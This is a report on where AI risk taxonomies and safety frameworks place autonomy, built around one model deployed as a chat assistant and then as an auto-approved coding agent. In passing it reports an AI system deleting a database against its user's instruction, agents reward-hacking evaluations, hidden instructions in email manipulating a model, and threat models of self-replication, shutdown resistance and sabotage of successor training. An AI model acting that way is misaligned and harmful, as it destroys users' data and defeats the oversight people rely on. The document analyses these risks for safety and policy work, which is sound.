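# Model Capability and Deployment Configuration in AI Risk Taxonomies: Where Autonomy Belongs

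## Models, deployments and the meanings of autonomy

An AI risk taxonomy sorts the risks of artificial intelligence into categories so that people can assess each risk and decide who should reduce it and how. Some taxonomies group risks by the harm that results, such as discrimination or fraud, and others group them by cause. Autonomy fits awkwardly into both kinds. In ordinary use the word means working without direction from others, and people apply it both to what an AI model can do unaided and to what the people running the model let it do unaided. A company can change what it permits in an afternoon by editing a settings file, but changing what the model can do usually takes new training.

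### What taxonomies are for

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) describes how different groups use taxonomies. Regulators and other policymakers use them to establish shared terms for rules and standards, auditors to decide what to check, companies to evaluate their own systems and prepare for failures, and academics to look for gaps in research.

The developer who trains a model and the deployer who uses it in a product or an office are often different companies. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, finds that responsibility for the risks of AI agents (systems that take actions as well as answer questions) is divided among developers, deployers, cloud platforms and open-source projects, none of which can make agents safe alone. A taxonomy category that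 traces a risk to the model therefore suggests that the developer is responsible, while one that traces it to a product's settings suggests that whoever chose those settings is responsible.

Existing schemes for classifying AI risks are somewhat inconsistent. Slattery and colleagues keep a public database of these risks at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and its 2025 version holds 1,612 risks from 65 documents. They found that documents could use the same word, such as "privacy", for different harms, and that categories often overlapped. Only eight of the 65 documents explicitly define risk. Six of those define it as some combination of how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. Another defines it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives.

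The remaining definition takes risk apart into its ingredients, which makes it more useful for asking where a risk comes from. It belongs to Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, who write:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

A hazard is a source of possible harm, and in the formula "hazard" means how severe and how common that source is. Exposure is the extent to which people, property or systems come into contact with the hazard. Vulnerability is how easily the hazard damages them on contact. Hendrycks and Mazeika illustrate the formula with leaks from a chemical plant. The owner can reduce the hazard by switching to less dangerous chemicals, exposure by building far from towns, and vulnerability by giving the workers protective clothing. They call the equation "notional", and the multiplication signs mean only that the factors interact, so the formula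 isn't meant for calculating a numerical result.

"Hazard" has more than one meaning. The chemicals in a chemical plant are what Hendrycks and Mazeika call an inherent hazard, one that the system itself characteristically poses, as distinct from hazards in the surrounding organisation, such as a poor safety culture. *Towards Concrete and Connected AI Risk Assessment (C2AIRA)* (2023), a mapping study of AI risk assessment methods, uses the word more widely, for any dangerous situation or condition arising from AI systems or related activities. That is closer to its meaning in system safety, the branch of engineering that studies how whole systems fail, where a hazard is a state of the whole system that can lead to a loss. The difference matters for autonomy. A model can contain a hazard in the sense of a source of harm, as a tank contains chlorine. But a model alone can hardly be a state of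 the whole system, so under the system safety definition engineers have to know what the model connects to before they can identify the hazard.

### The model and the layers around it

A model here means the trained network alone, without the software, tools and people around it. Most things the public calls "an AI" include much more than a model. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, divides an agent into four layers and explains them using the example of filing receipts after a business trip.

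In an agent that files expenses, the model reads a receipt and works out what to do with it, using knowledge and habits shaped by training. The harness is the set of instructions and guardrails the model operates under. These might require it to flag anything over a hundred dollars, or never to submit an expense before the user confirms. Tools are the services the model can use, such as email or the expense software. Without them, it can read the receipt but cannot file it. The environment is where the agent runs and the files, websites and systems it can reach. The same agent has access to different data on a corporate laptop than on a personal phone, and the stakes of a mistake also differ.

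Anthropic draws this division to show that an agent's behaviour "depends on all four layers working together", while most policy discussion looks at the model. The harness, the tools and the environment make up most of what this report calls the deployment configuration, which is the set of choices people make about a model's tools, permissions, approval rules, monitoring, users and setting. Some of these choices are very fine-grained. In Anthropic's products, a user can set an action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block". For example, the user can let the model read a calendar freely but require it to ask before sending an invitation.

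Papers draw the line between model and deployment in different places. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses "harness" to mean the software that runs the model in a loop and executes its tool calls, which is machinery more than instructions. In *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues work with the "AI system", which includes the model's weights (the numbers set by training), its standing instructions and any databases it consults. They include the instructions and databases because these can change what the system can do. A model with no skill at cyberattacks may still manage one if someone pastes the manual for an attack tool into its instructions. The line between model and deployment is therefore a useful convention, and a few things will always fall on both sides of it.

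### Capability, propensity and affordance

A capability is what a model can do when people properly equip it and elicit its best performance with well-chosen prompts and methods. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) reports a philosophical version of this idea, in which a system is capable of something if and only if it would reliably succeed if it "tried". Sharkey and colleagues point out that a system without an internet connection cannot browse the web right now, although it may have everything else that browsing requires. They call the ability that remains an absolute capability, and what the system can do in its present surroundings a contextual capability. They add a category in between for what the system could bring within reach by its own actions. For example, a model that cannot add two six-digit numbers might go online and find a calculator.

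A propensity is what a model tends to do when it has a choice. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model that usually declined to write harmful content. It could still write such content, as users showed by tricking it past its refusals.

An affordance is an opportunity to act that a model's surroundings give it, such as access to an email server. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) separates affordances from permissions, which are the actions people have authorised. A system might have the technical access to read a social media site but lack permission to post there. The playbook counts capabilities and propensities as "intrinsic" factors in risk, and affordances, permissions and the deployment context as "extrinsic" ones.

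Sharkey and colleagues' account of how these terms relate bears directly on autonomy. They argue that giving a system more affordances increases its contextual capabilities but not its absolute ones, so the model can do more without having learned anything.

The split between intrinsic and extrinsic is less clean for propensities than it looks. Stix and colleagues define a propensity as what a system tends to do under real-world conditions, including real-world prompts and safety mechanisms, and the deployer supplies many of those conditions. Sources also differ in how they use the terms. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a framework for governing agents, classes executing code as a capability and the design of the system around the model as an affordance. Stix and colleagues use permission to run code as an example of something the surroundings provide. Two assessors,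 each using a different one of these documents, could therefore describe the same agent accurately and appear to disagree about it.

### Three senses of autonomy

"Autonomy" inherits all of this. It has at least three senses in current writing, and each needs its own name.

*Autonomous capability* is the ability to complete long or complex tasks without human help. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) measures autonomy in this sense. It groups tasks by complexity and computes the share that an agent completes at each level. The agent's autonomy is then a "capability boundary", the most complex level at which it still succeeds with acceptable reliability. In *Defining AI Agents*, a survey of how researchers evaluate agents, Lassiter and Bent (2026) also treat autonomy as a capacity, in their case the capacity to operate without external guidance. Neither definition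 depends on whether anyone has allowed the agent to work alone.

*Granted autonomy* is the set of actions a deployment permits an AI system to take without human approval. Feng, McDonald and Zhang define autonomy similarly in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), as the extent to which an agent is designed to act without user involvement. They regard it as a design decision that developers can make separately from capability, and they want evaluators to measure the two separately. *AI-GRACE* (2026), a framework for companies deploying agents, requires evidence that the technology can support a use, permission under law, contract and company policy, and a decision by an accountable person who accepts the remaining risk. "None of these conditions establishes the others", and an organisation may authorise less than it could technically support.

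*Exercised autonomy* is how independently the system actually acts in use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of millions of interactions with its models, uses "autonomy" in this sense. The study says that autonomy emerges from the model's behaviour, how users supervise it and the product's design, and describes it as "not a fixed property of a model or system".

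In practice, a system can be autonomous in one sense but not another. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives the two clearest cases, a system with broad permissions that performs poorly on long tasks and a highly capable one that works under close supervision. A system can also exercise more or less autonomy than it is granted. For example, an agent may have permission to continue but still stop to ask a question, as Anthropic's coding agent often does.

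The opposite case is more worrying. An agent may need a person's approval for every action, but the person may approve everything without reading it. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) observes that such an agent's real autonomy is higher than its configuration indicates. It proposes checking how long reviewers take, how often they edit or reject proposals, and whether they notice wrong ones that testers have added to the queue. The actions in these test proposals are blocked so that a missed error does no damage.

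### One model in two deployments

Suppose a software company licenses a model and first offers it to its programmers as a chat assistant with no tools. The programmers describe what they need, and the model drafts code. A programmer reads the draft, copies it, tests it and decides whether to run it.

Some months later the company puts the same model, with the same weights, into a coding agent. A harness now runs the model in a loop and gives it a command line and credentials for production, meaning the live servers and databases that customers depend on. The company has switched on automatic approval, so commands run without anyone confirming them.

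Suppose a programmer asks a model for help clearing out old customer records, and the model misreads the request and writes a command that deletes current ones. In a chat window, the command is only text, and the programmer may catch the mistake, try the command on a test copy first, or paste it straight into production. If the model is deployed as a coding agent, the same command deletes the records as soon as the model writes it. Stix and colleagues cite a similar case, in which an AI system deleted an entire database after its user had told it not to modify the code.

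| | Chat assistant | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Same | Same |
| Capability when properly equipped | Same | Same |
| Propensity | A tendency to guess shows up in drafts | Perhaps the same tendency, under new instructions |
| Affordances | A chat window | Command line and production credentials |
| Granted autonomy | None: a person runs all the code | Every command the credentials allow |
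| Exercised autonomy | Very little | Depends on the task, the supervision and how often the model stops to ask |

The entry for propensity is the least certain. If the model guesses when it should ask, it may already have had that habit in the chat product, where guessing does less harm than in production. But an instruction in the harness to keep going until the task is finished could also bring out behaviour that nobody saw in the chat product. The company would have to test the agent as configured to find out. Autonomous capability is the same in both columns because the definition assumes proper equipment, yet a test of the chat assistant alone would have shown almost none of it.

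In Hendrycks and Mazeika's formula, exposure has increased because the model's errors now reach live data directly. Vulnerability has not changed, since it depends on things like whether the company keeps backups. The hazard may also be unchanged if "hazard" means the model's tendency to write destructive commands. If it means a state of the whole system, the company created a new hazard when it combined that tendency with the credentials and the automatic approval.

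Existing taxonomies have categories for this sort of event, but their descriptions tend to mix the model's behavior with the deployment's configuration. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), which serves auditors, gives the example of an agent with deletion access that over-interprets an instruction. The access comes from the deployment and the over-interpretation from the model, and the harm requires both. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) has a category called "Autonomy and Control Risks" that includes both the loss of oversight that grows as people grant agents more autonomy and agents copying themselves and resisting shutdown.

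The coding agent is riskier than the chat assistant, even though both use the same model. Where should a taxonomy place the added risk?

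## Where current risk taxonomies put autonomy

Current taxonomies would put the coding agent's added risk in different categories, and some would put it in two. Part of the disagreement is only verbal, because "autonomy" means autonomous capability in one document, granted autonomy in another, and human freedom in a few categories. A category's description is therefore a better guide to what it covers than its title.

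### Capabilities, affordances and approval

The European Union's taxonomy carries the most legal weight. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose AI models pose "systemic risk", and these companies can follow a code of practice to help show that they meet those duties. The July 2025 safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) lists the sources of systemic risk in Appendix 1.3. A source is any factor that might give rise to such a risk, alone or together with others. The appendix separately lists model capabilities, model propensities, and "model affordances and other systemic risk sources".

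Autonomy and tools each appear on two of the lists, once as something the model can do and once as something its surroundings allow. The 14 capabilities include "capabilities to operate autonomously" and "capabilities to use tools". The 13 affordances and other sources include "access to tools" and "level of human oversight (e.g. degree of model autonomy)".

This comes close to separating autonomous capability from granted autonomy, but the wording blurs the distinction. "Degree of model autonomy" sounds like a trait of the model, yet it appears as an example of how closely people supervise. The affordance list also mixes things people choose, such as the number of users and the release strategy, with how easily an attacker can remove a model's guardrails, which depends heavily on how the developer trained it. An item's place on the list therefore shows little more than that it is neither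 a capability nor a propensity, and doesn't show who made the choice.

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, split up tools in the same way but leave autonomy whole. They work at the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment (CARMA), and they adapt a method that nuclear and aerospace engineers use to estimate how likely a chain of failures is and how much harm it would do. Their taxonomy of AI hazards has four top categories:

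- Capabilities are the system's abilities to perform tasks or functions.
- Domain knowledge is expertise that could enable harm, for instance in biology or cybersecurity.
- Affordances are the "inputs, configurations, and surroundings" that let the system function and interact with its environment.
- Impact domains are where the harm lands: on individuals, society or the biosphere.

"Autonomy" is in the Agency group of the Capability category, next to "Situational Awareness" and "Persistence of Intent". "Programmatic Tool Use" is also a capability, while "Tool Accessibility" and "Access Control" are affordances. No affordance has a name like "oversight" or "approval". The appendix gives only labels for these categories, so the meaning of "Autonomy" must be inferred from its position, which suggests autonomous capability. The word also appears under impact domains, in "Autonomy & Agency" and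 "Collective Autonomy & Governance", where it refers to something people could lose.

An assessor would have trouble finding where to record that a company had switched on automatic approval. "Access Control" is the nearest affordance, but approval differs from access, since the coding agent could have the same credentials whether or not a person confirms each command. "Autonomy" fits the ordinary meaning of the setting, but using it would record a deployer's choice as an ability of the system.

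The gap appears when an assessor applies the taxonomy's accompanying method, which Wisakanto and colleagues call bottleneck analysis. The assessor imagines one aspect of a system at its maximum, keeps everything else the same, and asks what new risks arise. For the chat assistant, more autonomous capability would add little danger to the customer database, because the assistant can't reach it. More tool access would add danger, but less if a programmer still had to confirm every command. The assessor would next imagine the assistant running commands without confirmation, but the taxonomy has no obvious aspect for that.

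Wisakanto and colleagues have assessors record the deployment elsewhere. Before starting, assessors write down their assumptions about the system, including its intended uses, plug-in access and guardrails. One sample entry is "system has no direct internet access". The whole assessment then depends on that configuration, so a company that changes a setting may invalidate many of the estimates at once. The taxonomy also deliberately lets categories overlap so that assessors can study how aspects interact. An assessor could therefore reasonably file automatic approval under two categories.

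### What counts as the model

The EU code separates capabilities from affordances, but its definition of "model" makes that separation matter less. In the glossary, Samwald and colleagues explain that one model may have many versions, including "versions with access to different tools" and versions with different safety measures. By default, "model" refers to all the versions that together make up the systemic risk, including the most advanced versions, those with few or no safety measures, and those in wide use. On a natural reading, the chat assistant and the coding agent are two versions of the same model.

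Because of this definition, providers have to test a model with tools and surrounding software equivalent to those they expect it to have in use, based on the products they plan for it and those they know people have built on similar models. Providers are therefore responsible for anticipating deployments, including those that other companies will build. They may also choose a change in affordances as the trigger for a new round of lighter tests. When a provider wants to treat a new model as no riskier than an older one, the comparison includes affordances because they count among "the model's characteristics".

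The chapter applies only to model providers, and other parts of the AI Act deal with AI systems. But under the chapter's opening principles, providers should consider the system architecture and the software that others may build around the model, as far as they can reasonably foresee them.

The Act itself puts more weight on the model. It defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", and high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. Affordances can therefore contribute to a systemic risk but cannot create one alone. A company that gave a weak, outdated model full control of its production database without requiring approvals would be running a serious risk, but not a systemic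 one in the Act's sense.

Samwald and colleagues name four systemic risks that every provider covered by the chapter must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Autonomy is a possible source of these risks but isn't on the list. The entry for loss of control covers people becoming unable to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Its suggested causes include misalignment with human values, deception, self-replication and power-seeking, all of which are possible traits or behaviors of the model. The entry doesn't mention users handing over control by switching off approvals, though its general wording could still cover that.

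The code also doesn't specify which sources contribute to which of the four risks. Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) filled this gap in *Bench-2-CoP* by asking experts in AI safety, ethics and regulation to trace plausible pathways from sources to harms. They put autonomy under cyberattacks and loss of control, but not under manipulation or weapons. Another group might well disagree, since an agent that could run a persuasion campaign for weeks without help also seems relevant to manipulation.

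Prandi and colleagues describe the autonomy capability as the "ability to operate independently, make decisions, or pursue goals without human oversight". The last three words add a condition that the code lists under affordances. Someone applying this description to a closely supervised product might wrongly conclude that its model lacked the capability.

For their main result, they used a language model to sort 194,955 questions from six well-known benchmarks by the capability or propensity each one tests, after checking its judgements against those of human experts. Only five questions tested autonomy, four of them in MMLU, a collection of exam-style questions on 57 subjects. The 844 questions relevant to loss of control hardly help, since 813 of them concern misalignment and mostly test knowledge of ethical theories.

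We would expect a count this low from question-and-answer tests, which give a model no long task to finish. Prandi and colleagues also left out benchmarks focused on coding accuracy. The result is good evidence that exam-style benchmarks can't support a claim about autonomous capability, but it doesn't show that nobody tests for it. The study didn't count affordances, so it leaves out tool access and human oversight, the parts of the EU's taxonomy that distinguish the coding agent from the chat assistant.

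### Delegation and supplied capabilities

MIT's AI risk database has no category for AI autonomy. Slattery and colleagues sort its risks into seven domains, such as misinformation and privacy, and 24 subdomains, two of which partly cover autonomy.

Subdomain 5.2, "Loss of human agency and autonomy", is about the autonomy of people. It covers humans delegating key decisions to AI systems, and AI systems making decisions that reduce human control. As a result, people may feel disempowered or lose mental skills. Delegation is close to granted autonomy, since someone has decided to let the system act, but the subdomain covers only how this affects the people who delegate. A company that lets an agent run commands and loses its customer records has also delegated a decision, but the harm is lost data rather than disempowerment or lost mental skills.

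Subdomain 7.2, "AI possessing dangerous capabilities", covers systems that "develop, access, or are provided with" capabilities that increase their potential for mass harm. A model might develop a capability in training, or a deployer might provide one by connecting a tool. The word "possessing" suggests a property of the model, but the definition includes both cases, so the category number alone doesn't show which occurred.

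In the 2025 version of the database, subdomain 5.2 held 3% of the risks and 7.2 held 4%. A third of the documents mentioned a risk in 5.2, and a quarter mentioned one in 7.2. The domain containing 7.2, on the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems, held 26% of the risks, and the domain containing 5.2, on human-computer interaction, held 7%. These percentages measure how often authors have described a risk, not how often it causes harm. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Risk Repository* has since grown to more than 1,700 risks from 74 frameworks, and the wording of both subdomains is essentially unchanged.

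Alongside the domains, the database has a second taxonomy that sorts risks by cause. It looks like the natural place for a distinction between model and deployment, but none of its three fields records one:

| Field | Coded shares in the 2025 version |
|---|---|
| Entity whose decision or action causes the risk | AI 41%, human 39%, other 20% |
| Intent | Unintentional 35%, intentional 34%, other 31% |
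| Timing | Post-deployment 62%, pre-deployment 13%, other 25% |

Slattery and colleagues coded each risk as its source presented it, and "Other" includes cases where the source was ambiguous. The near tie between AI and human causes therefore reflects how people write about AI risk rather than measuring where risk comes from.

In the running example, these fields don't capture the human decision to switch on automatic approval. When a programmer pastes the chat assistant's faulty command into production, the entity is most naturally "human", because a person ran it, but when the coding agent runs the same command, the entity is most naturally "AI". No other field changes, since both accidents are unintentional and happen after deployment. The entity changes to "AI" even though a human decision made the difference. Someone who filtered the database for human causes to find risks that better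 settings could prevent might therefore exclude the agent's accident.

The timing field doesn't help either. A company chooses its approval rules before or during deployment, and the harm comes afterwards. The label "post-deployment" is correct for the harm but doesn't show where the opportunity for it came from.

### Autonomy as a choice in the application

Two other classifications put autonomy outside the model. The first is the *Framework for the Classification of AI Systems* (2022), from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). It describes a system along five dimensions: People and Planet, Economic Context, Data and Input, AI Model, and Task and Output. Policymakers can then use that description to think about risk. The framework places autonomy under Task and Output. The AI Model dimension covers matters such as how developers built the model and how it produces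 its results.

The OECD framework classifies action autonomy by how much a person is involved. At the lowest level, the system cannot act on its own output, and people can use or ignore its suggestions. At the next level, it acts if a person agrees. Above that, it acts unless a person vetoes the action, and at the highest level it acts without human involvement. These levels describe granted autonomy and do not depend on the model's skill. The chat assistant goes at the bottom of the scale and the coding agent at the top. The framework associates the Task and Output dimension with system integrators, who fit a model into a working product, and the AI Model dimension with developers and modellers.

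The second classification comes from security engineering. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) publishes a ranked list of the ten most important security risks for applications built on large language models. One entry, *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, describes agency, the ability to call functions or work with other systems in response to a prompt, as something that "an LLM-based system is often granted" by its developer. The developer here is whoever builds the application, who may have no part in training the model.

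Excessive agency is a vulnerability that lets a model's unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated output cause damage, "regardless of what is causing the LLM to malfunction". The model may have made something up, or an attacker may have hidden instructions in an email it read. For this category the reason doesn't matter. OWASP looks for the root cause in one or more of three places, and the coding agent gives an example of each:

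- *Excessive functionality* means that the agent's tools can do more than its job requires. OWASP advises against open-ended tools such as one that runs any shell command, which is what the coding agent has.
- *Excessive permissions* means that the tools have more access to other systems than they need. OWASP's example is a tool meant only for reading a database that connects with an account that can also change and delete records. The coding agent's production credentials may well have this fault.
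- *Excessive autonomy* means that the application carries out high-impact actions without independently checking and approving them. Here OWASP's example is almost the running example itself, a tool that deletes a user's documents without asking for confirmation.

This category fits the accident more closely than any other in this comparison. Under it, the model's misreading of the request is a trigger, and the software company set up all the root causes. But what counts as "excessive" depends on what the application is for. A coding agent that maintains databases may need the right to delete records, while one that drafts web pages does not. An assessor therefore can't apply the category to a model, or even to a list of permissions, without knowing the agent's job.

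OWASP's excessive agency category mostly does not apply to the chat assistant, which has no tools to misuse. OWASP treats too little scrutiny of a model's output as a separate problem, and a programmer who pastes a faulty command into production without reading it is closer to that case.

OWASP (2026) published a new edition of the list in August. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* describes the new entry as covering systems with more functionality, permissions or autonomy than necessary, so the new edition seems to keep the three-part structure. ReversingLabs, a software security company, reports that the project's leaders now advise people to improve the system around a model instead of trying to make the model immune to manipulation. This advice is consistent with placing the risk in the deployment.

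Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third in the new edition of the OWASP Top 10. The rise is better evidence of what security practitioners worry about than of where accidents come from, so it is weak evidence that deployment settings now cause more of the damage. Lambros and Wilson (2026), in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, explain that three quarters of the ranking's weight came from a survey of about 29 practitioners and one quarter from 6,639 labelled incidents. Across all the candidate risks, the two sources agreed only weakly, and Lambros and Wilson could not rule out that the agreement was due to chance. They also could not clearly separate excessive agency from the two risks ranked just below it.

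### Categories that leave autonomy out

The *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (NIST AI 600-1, 2024), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists 12 risks, including "Human-AI Configuration". Despite its name, this category concerns human psychology more than deployment settings. It covers arrangements or interactions that lead people to treat an AI system as human, avoid it irrationally, trust it too much or become emotionally attached to it.

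Some failures of oversight fit this category. A reviewer who approves every command without reading it shows automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgement, which is part of the category's definition. But the company in the running example has switched on automatic approval, so it has no reviewer who could show this bias. Someone at the company may have trusted the agent too much when choosing that setting, which would fit the category on a generous reading. None of the 12 categories covers the permissions themselves. NIST recognises that risks can arise at different levels, but it treats "model or system" as one level, separate from the particular application and the wider ecosystem.

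AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, does not cover autonomy. Its first full version, from December 2024, tests chat systems with prompts designed to draw out harmful answers and sorts the results into 12 hazard categories based on content, including violent crimes, hate, privacy and specialised advice. "Hazard" here means roughly a kind of harmful answer, which is narrower than its meaning in system safety.

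A command that deletes customer records contains nothing hateful, violent or indecent, and database administrators write similar commands every day. It is dangerous when the system issuing it is connected to a live database, and a test that looks only at the text of an answer can't detect that connection. This isn't really a fault in AILuminate, which MLCommons built to test chat systems, but it becomes a problem if a company relies on the chat assistant's good result when it approves the coding agent.

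### Filing the coding agent

The EU's code and OWASP's list cover almost the same facts about the coding agent, namely its tools, its access and the absence of human approval, but they assign responsibility to different companies. The code requires the model's provider to foresee such arrangements and assess what they add to systemic risk, while OWASP's category makes the company that built the agent responsible for fixing them. In the running example, the software company licensed its model from another company, and that provider may never learn that the software company switched on automatic approval. The code requires providers to describe how their models fit into larger systems only as far as they are aware of it.

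The table shows where the deletion of the customer records falls in each taxonomy. Some entries are judgement calls, especially those for the CARMA and MIT taxonomies, whose definitions allow more than one answer.

| Framework | Where autonomy goes | Where the deleted records go | Responsible party implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code, Samwald and colleagues | Capabilities, and again under affordances | "Access to tools" and "level of human oversight", as sources; the harm is too small to be a systemic risk | Model provider |
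| CARMA taxonomy, Wisakanto and colleagues | Capability, in the Agency group | "Tool Accessibility", with "Autonomy" or "Access Control" for the missing approval | None |
| MIT domains, Slattery and colleagues | No category; delegation is in 5.2 and supplied capabilities are in 7.2 | Probably 7.3, lack of capability or robustness; possibly 5.2 | None |
| MIT causes, Slattery and colleagues | No field | AI, unintentional, post-deployment | None; the entity field names the AI as the cause |
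| OECD framework | Task and Output | The highest level of action autonomy | System integrator |
| Excessive Agency, OWASP | A root cause, next to functionality and permissions | Excessive autonomy and probably excessive permissions | Application developer |
| NIST AI 600-1 | No category; "Human-AI Configuration" is the nearest | "Human-AI Configuration", if someone trusted the agent too much | No single party |
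| AILuminate | No category | Nowhere | Developer of the chat system under test |

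## The case for treating autonomy as a property of the model

Under the EU's code, the company that trained a model has to think ahead about what other companies will build with it. The argument for filing autonomy under the model starts from the same idea, and it runs roughly as follows:

1. Autonomous capability comes from training. A harness can bring it out, but no setting can give it to a model that lacks it.
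2. The developer can measure it before release.
3. Once the weights are public, or many customers have broad access, the developer can no longer fix the configuration.
4. An assessment before release therefore has to assume the most autonomous deployment that is plausible. For the purposes of that assessment, autonomy is a fact about the model.

In the running example, if the developer had rated the model only as a chat assistant, that rating would have been badly wrong once the software company turned the model into a coding agent.

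The argument also needs a premise that the list leaves out, and this premise is the weakest part of the case. To assume the most autonomous plausible deployment, the developer has to know at release roughly what that deployment would look like and how well the model would perform in it.

### Measuring autonomous capability

The best-known measure of autonomous capability is the time horizon, explained in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* by METR, a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a human expert needs for tasks at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. The horizon therefore measures task difficulty, and METR warns that it is not the length of time an AI can act autonomously.

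To find out how long the tasks take, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt them, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It then runs an AI agent on each task six times. Reviewers check suspicious runs for reward hacks, in which the agent gets a passing score without really doing the task. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the task's length. One way to write the curve is:

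P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ H − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, H is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is one half. The same curve gives an 80% horizon, which is always shorter. If β were 0.7, the 80% horizon would be about a quarter of the 50% horizon.

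A model that succeeds half the time on tasks at its horizon may still succeed every time on some of them and fail every time on others. METR gives the example of GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

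METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), found that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, which is roughly tenfold growth in a year. For models released between 2019 and early 2025, time horizons doubled about every seven months, or a little more than threefold growth in a year. Public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

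This growth is good evidence that autonomous capability comes from training. *METR Time Horizons*, a page where the research group Epoch AI republishes the figures, reports that METR ran most models in the same harness, with slight changes for two. Better harnesses therefore can't explain most of the rise in those results. METR now chooses among several harnesses for each model, so some of the more recent gains may come from the software around the models.

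A model can't run a program on its own, so METR combines each one with a harness, which it calls a scaffold. It tries the combination on a small set of tasks, fixes failures unrelated to the model's ability, and then runs the main test. The human experts generally get the same instructions and affordances as the agents.

A defender of the model view can accept this, because capability, as defined earlier, already assumes proper equipment. Engineers also have to mount an engine on a test stand before they can measure its power. But METR's published number is for a model in a particular good harness, and a different harness could give a different one.

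The horizon also has wide error bars. In a January note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) put them at about a factor of two in each direction, and wider for the best models of the time. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but counting failed human attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28–47%. A developer can therefore be fairly confident that the next model will have a longer horizon than the last one, but much less confident about how long it will be.

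A bigger difficulty with assigning each model one autonomy level is that time horizons vary enormously between kinds of work. METR found them 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer-use tasks than for software tasks, partly because the models were poor at interpreting images. At that ratio, a model with a two-hour horizon on software would have a horizon of one to three minutes on visual computer use. Even if autonomous capability comes from training, a single model has different levels of it for different kinds of work.

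### Autonomy in the companies' safety frameworks

Leading AI companies publish frontier safety frameworks, which describe which capabilities would make a model dangerous enough to need stronger protections. The early frameworks treated autonomy as a category of model capability. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked "model autonomy" as one of four risks, and Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, listed autonomy as one of four domains. Anthropic's October 2024 policy used a narrower category. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policies, lists "autonomous R&D" as one of the policy's higher-risk capabilities.

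OpenAI and Google DeepMind narrowed their categories in 2025. OpenAI's April 2025 framework has a category called "Autonomous Replication and Adaptation", as Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) note in *Risk Tiers*, a memo based on a meeting of experts in Oxford. The framework has a separate category for AI self-improvement. Google DeepMind dropped its autonomy domain that year and kept thresholds for automating machine-learning research. The change makes sense, since autonomy does no damage alone, while it is clearer what could go wrong with a model that can copy itself or replace a research team.

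Anthropic's older rules come close to a pure version of the model view, because deployment decisions began with what the model could do. Under the May 2025 version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could deploy a model if its capabilities were far enough below the thresholds. If the model had passed a threshold, the company could still deploy it after putting the required safeguards in place and assessing the model again.

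The table of thresholds in the April 2026 version of Anthropic's policy has a column headed "Capability or usage threshold". The sabotage row covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have "extensive access to sensitive assets", and that have a moderate capacity for autonomous operation and subterfuge. Only the last of these is a capability; reliance and access depend on the deployment, so a company could move a model across the threshold by changing its access. Anthropic expects the threshold to apply first to systems used inside AI companies, where a model could interfere with the training of its successors.

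Another row covers automated research and development. Anthropic would consider this threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. This is a demanding test of autonomous capability. Anthropic would also consider the threshold met if it observed or expected two years of normal AI progress in one year, with automation a plausible cause. This second test measures the pace of research, which depends on staff, computing power and working methods as well as on any one model.

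Anthropic has revised the policy three times since then, most recently in July, and its August 2026 *Risk Report* includes an updated threshold for automating AI research. The report still uses autonomy as a heading, but "Autonomy threat model 1" is about misaligned models in high-stakes settings, so it combines a trait of the model, misalignment, with the setting where the model is deployed.

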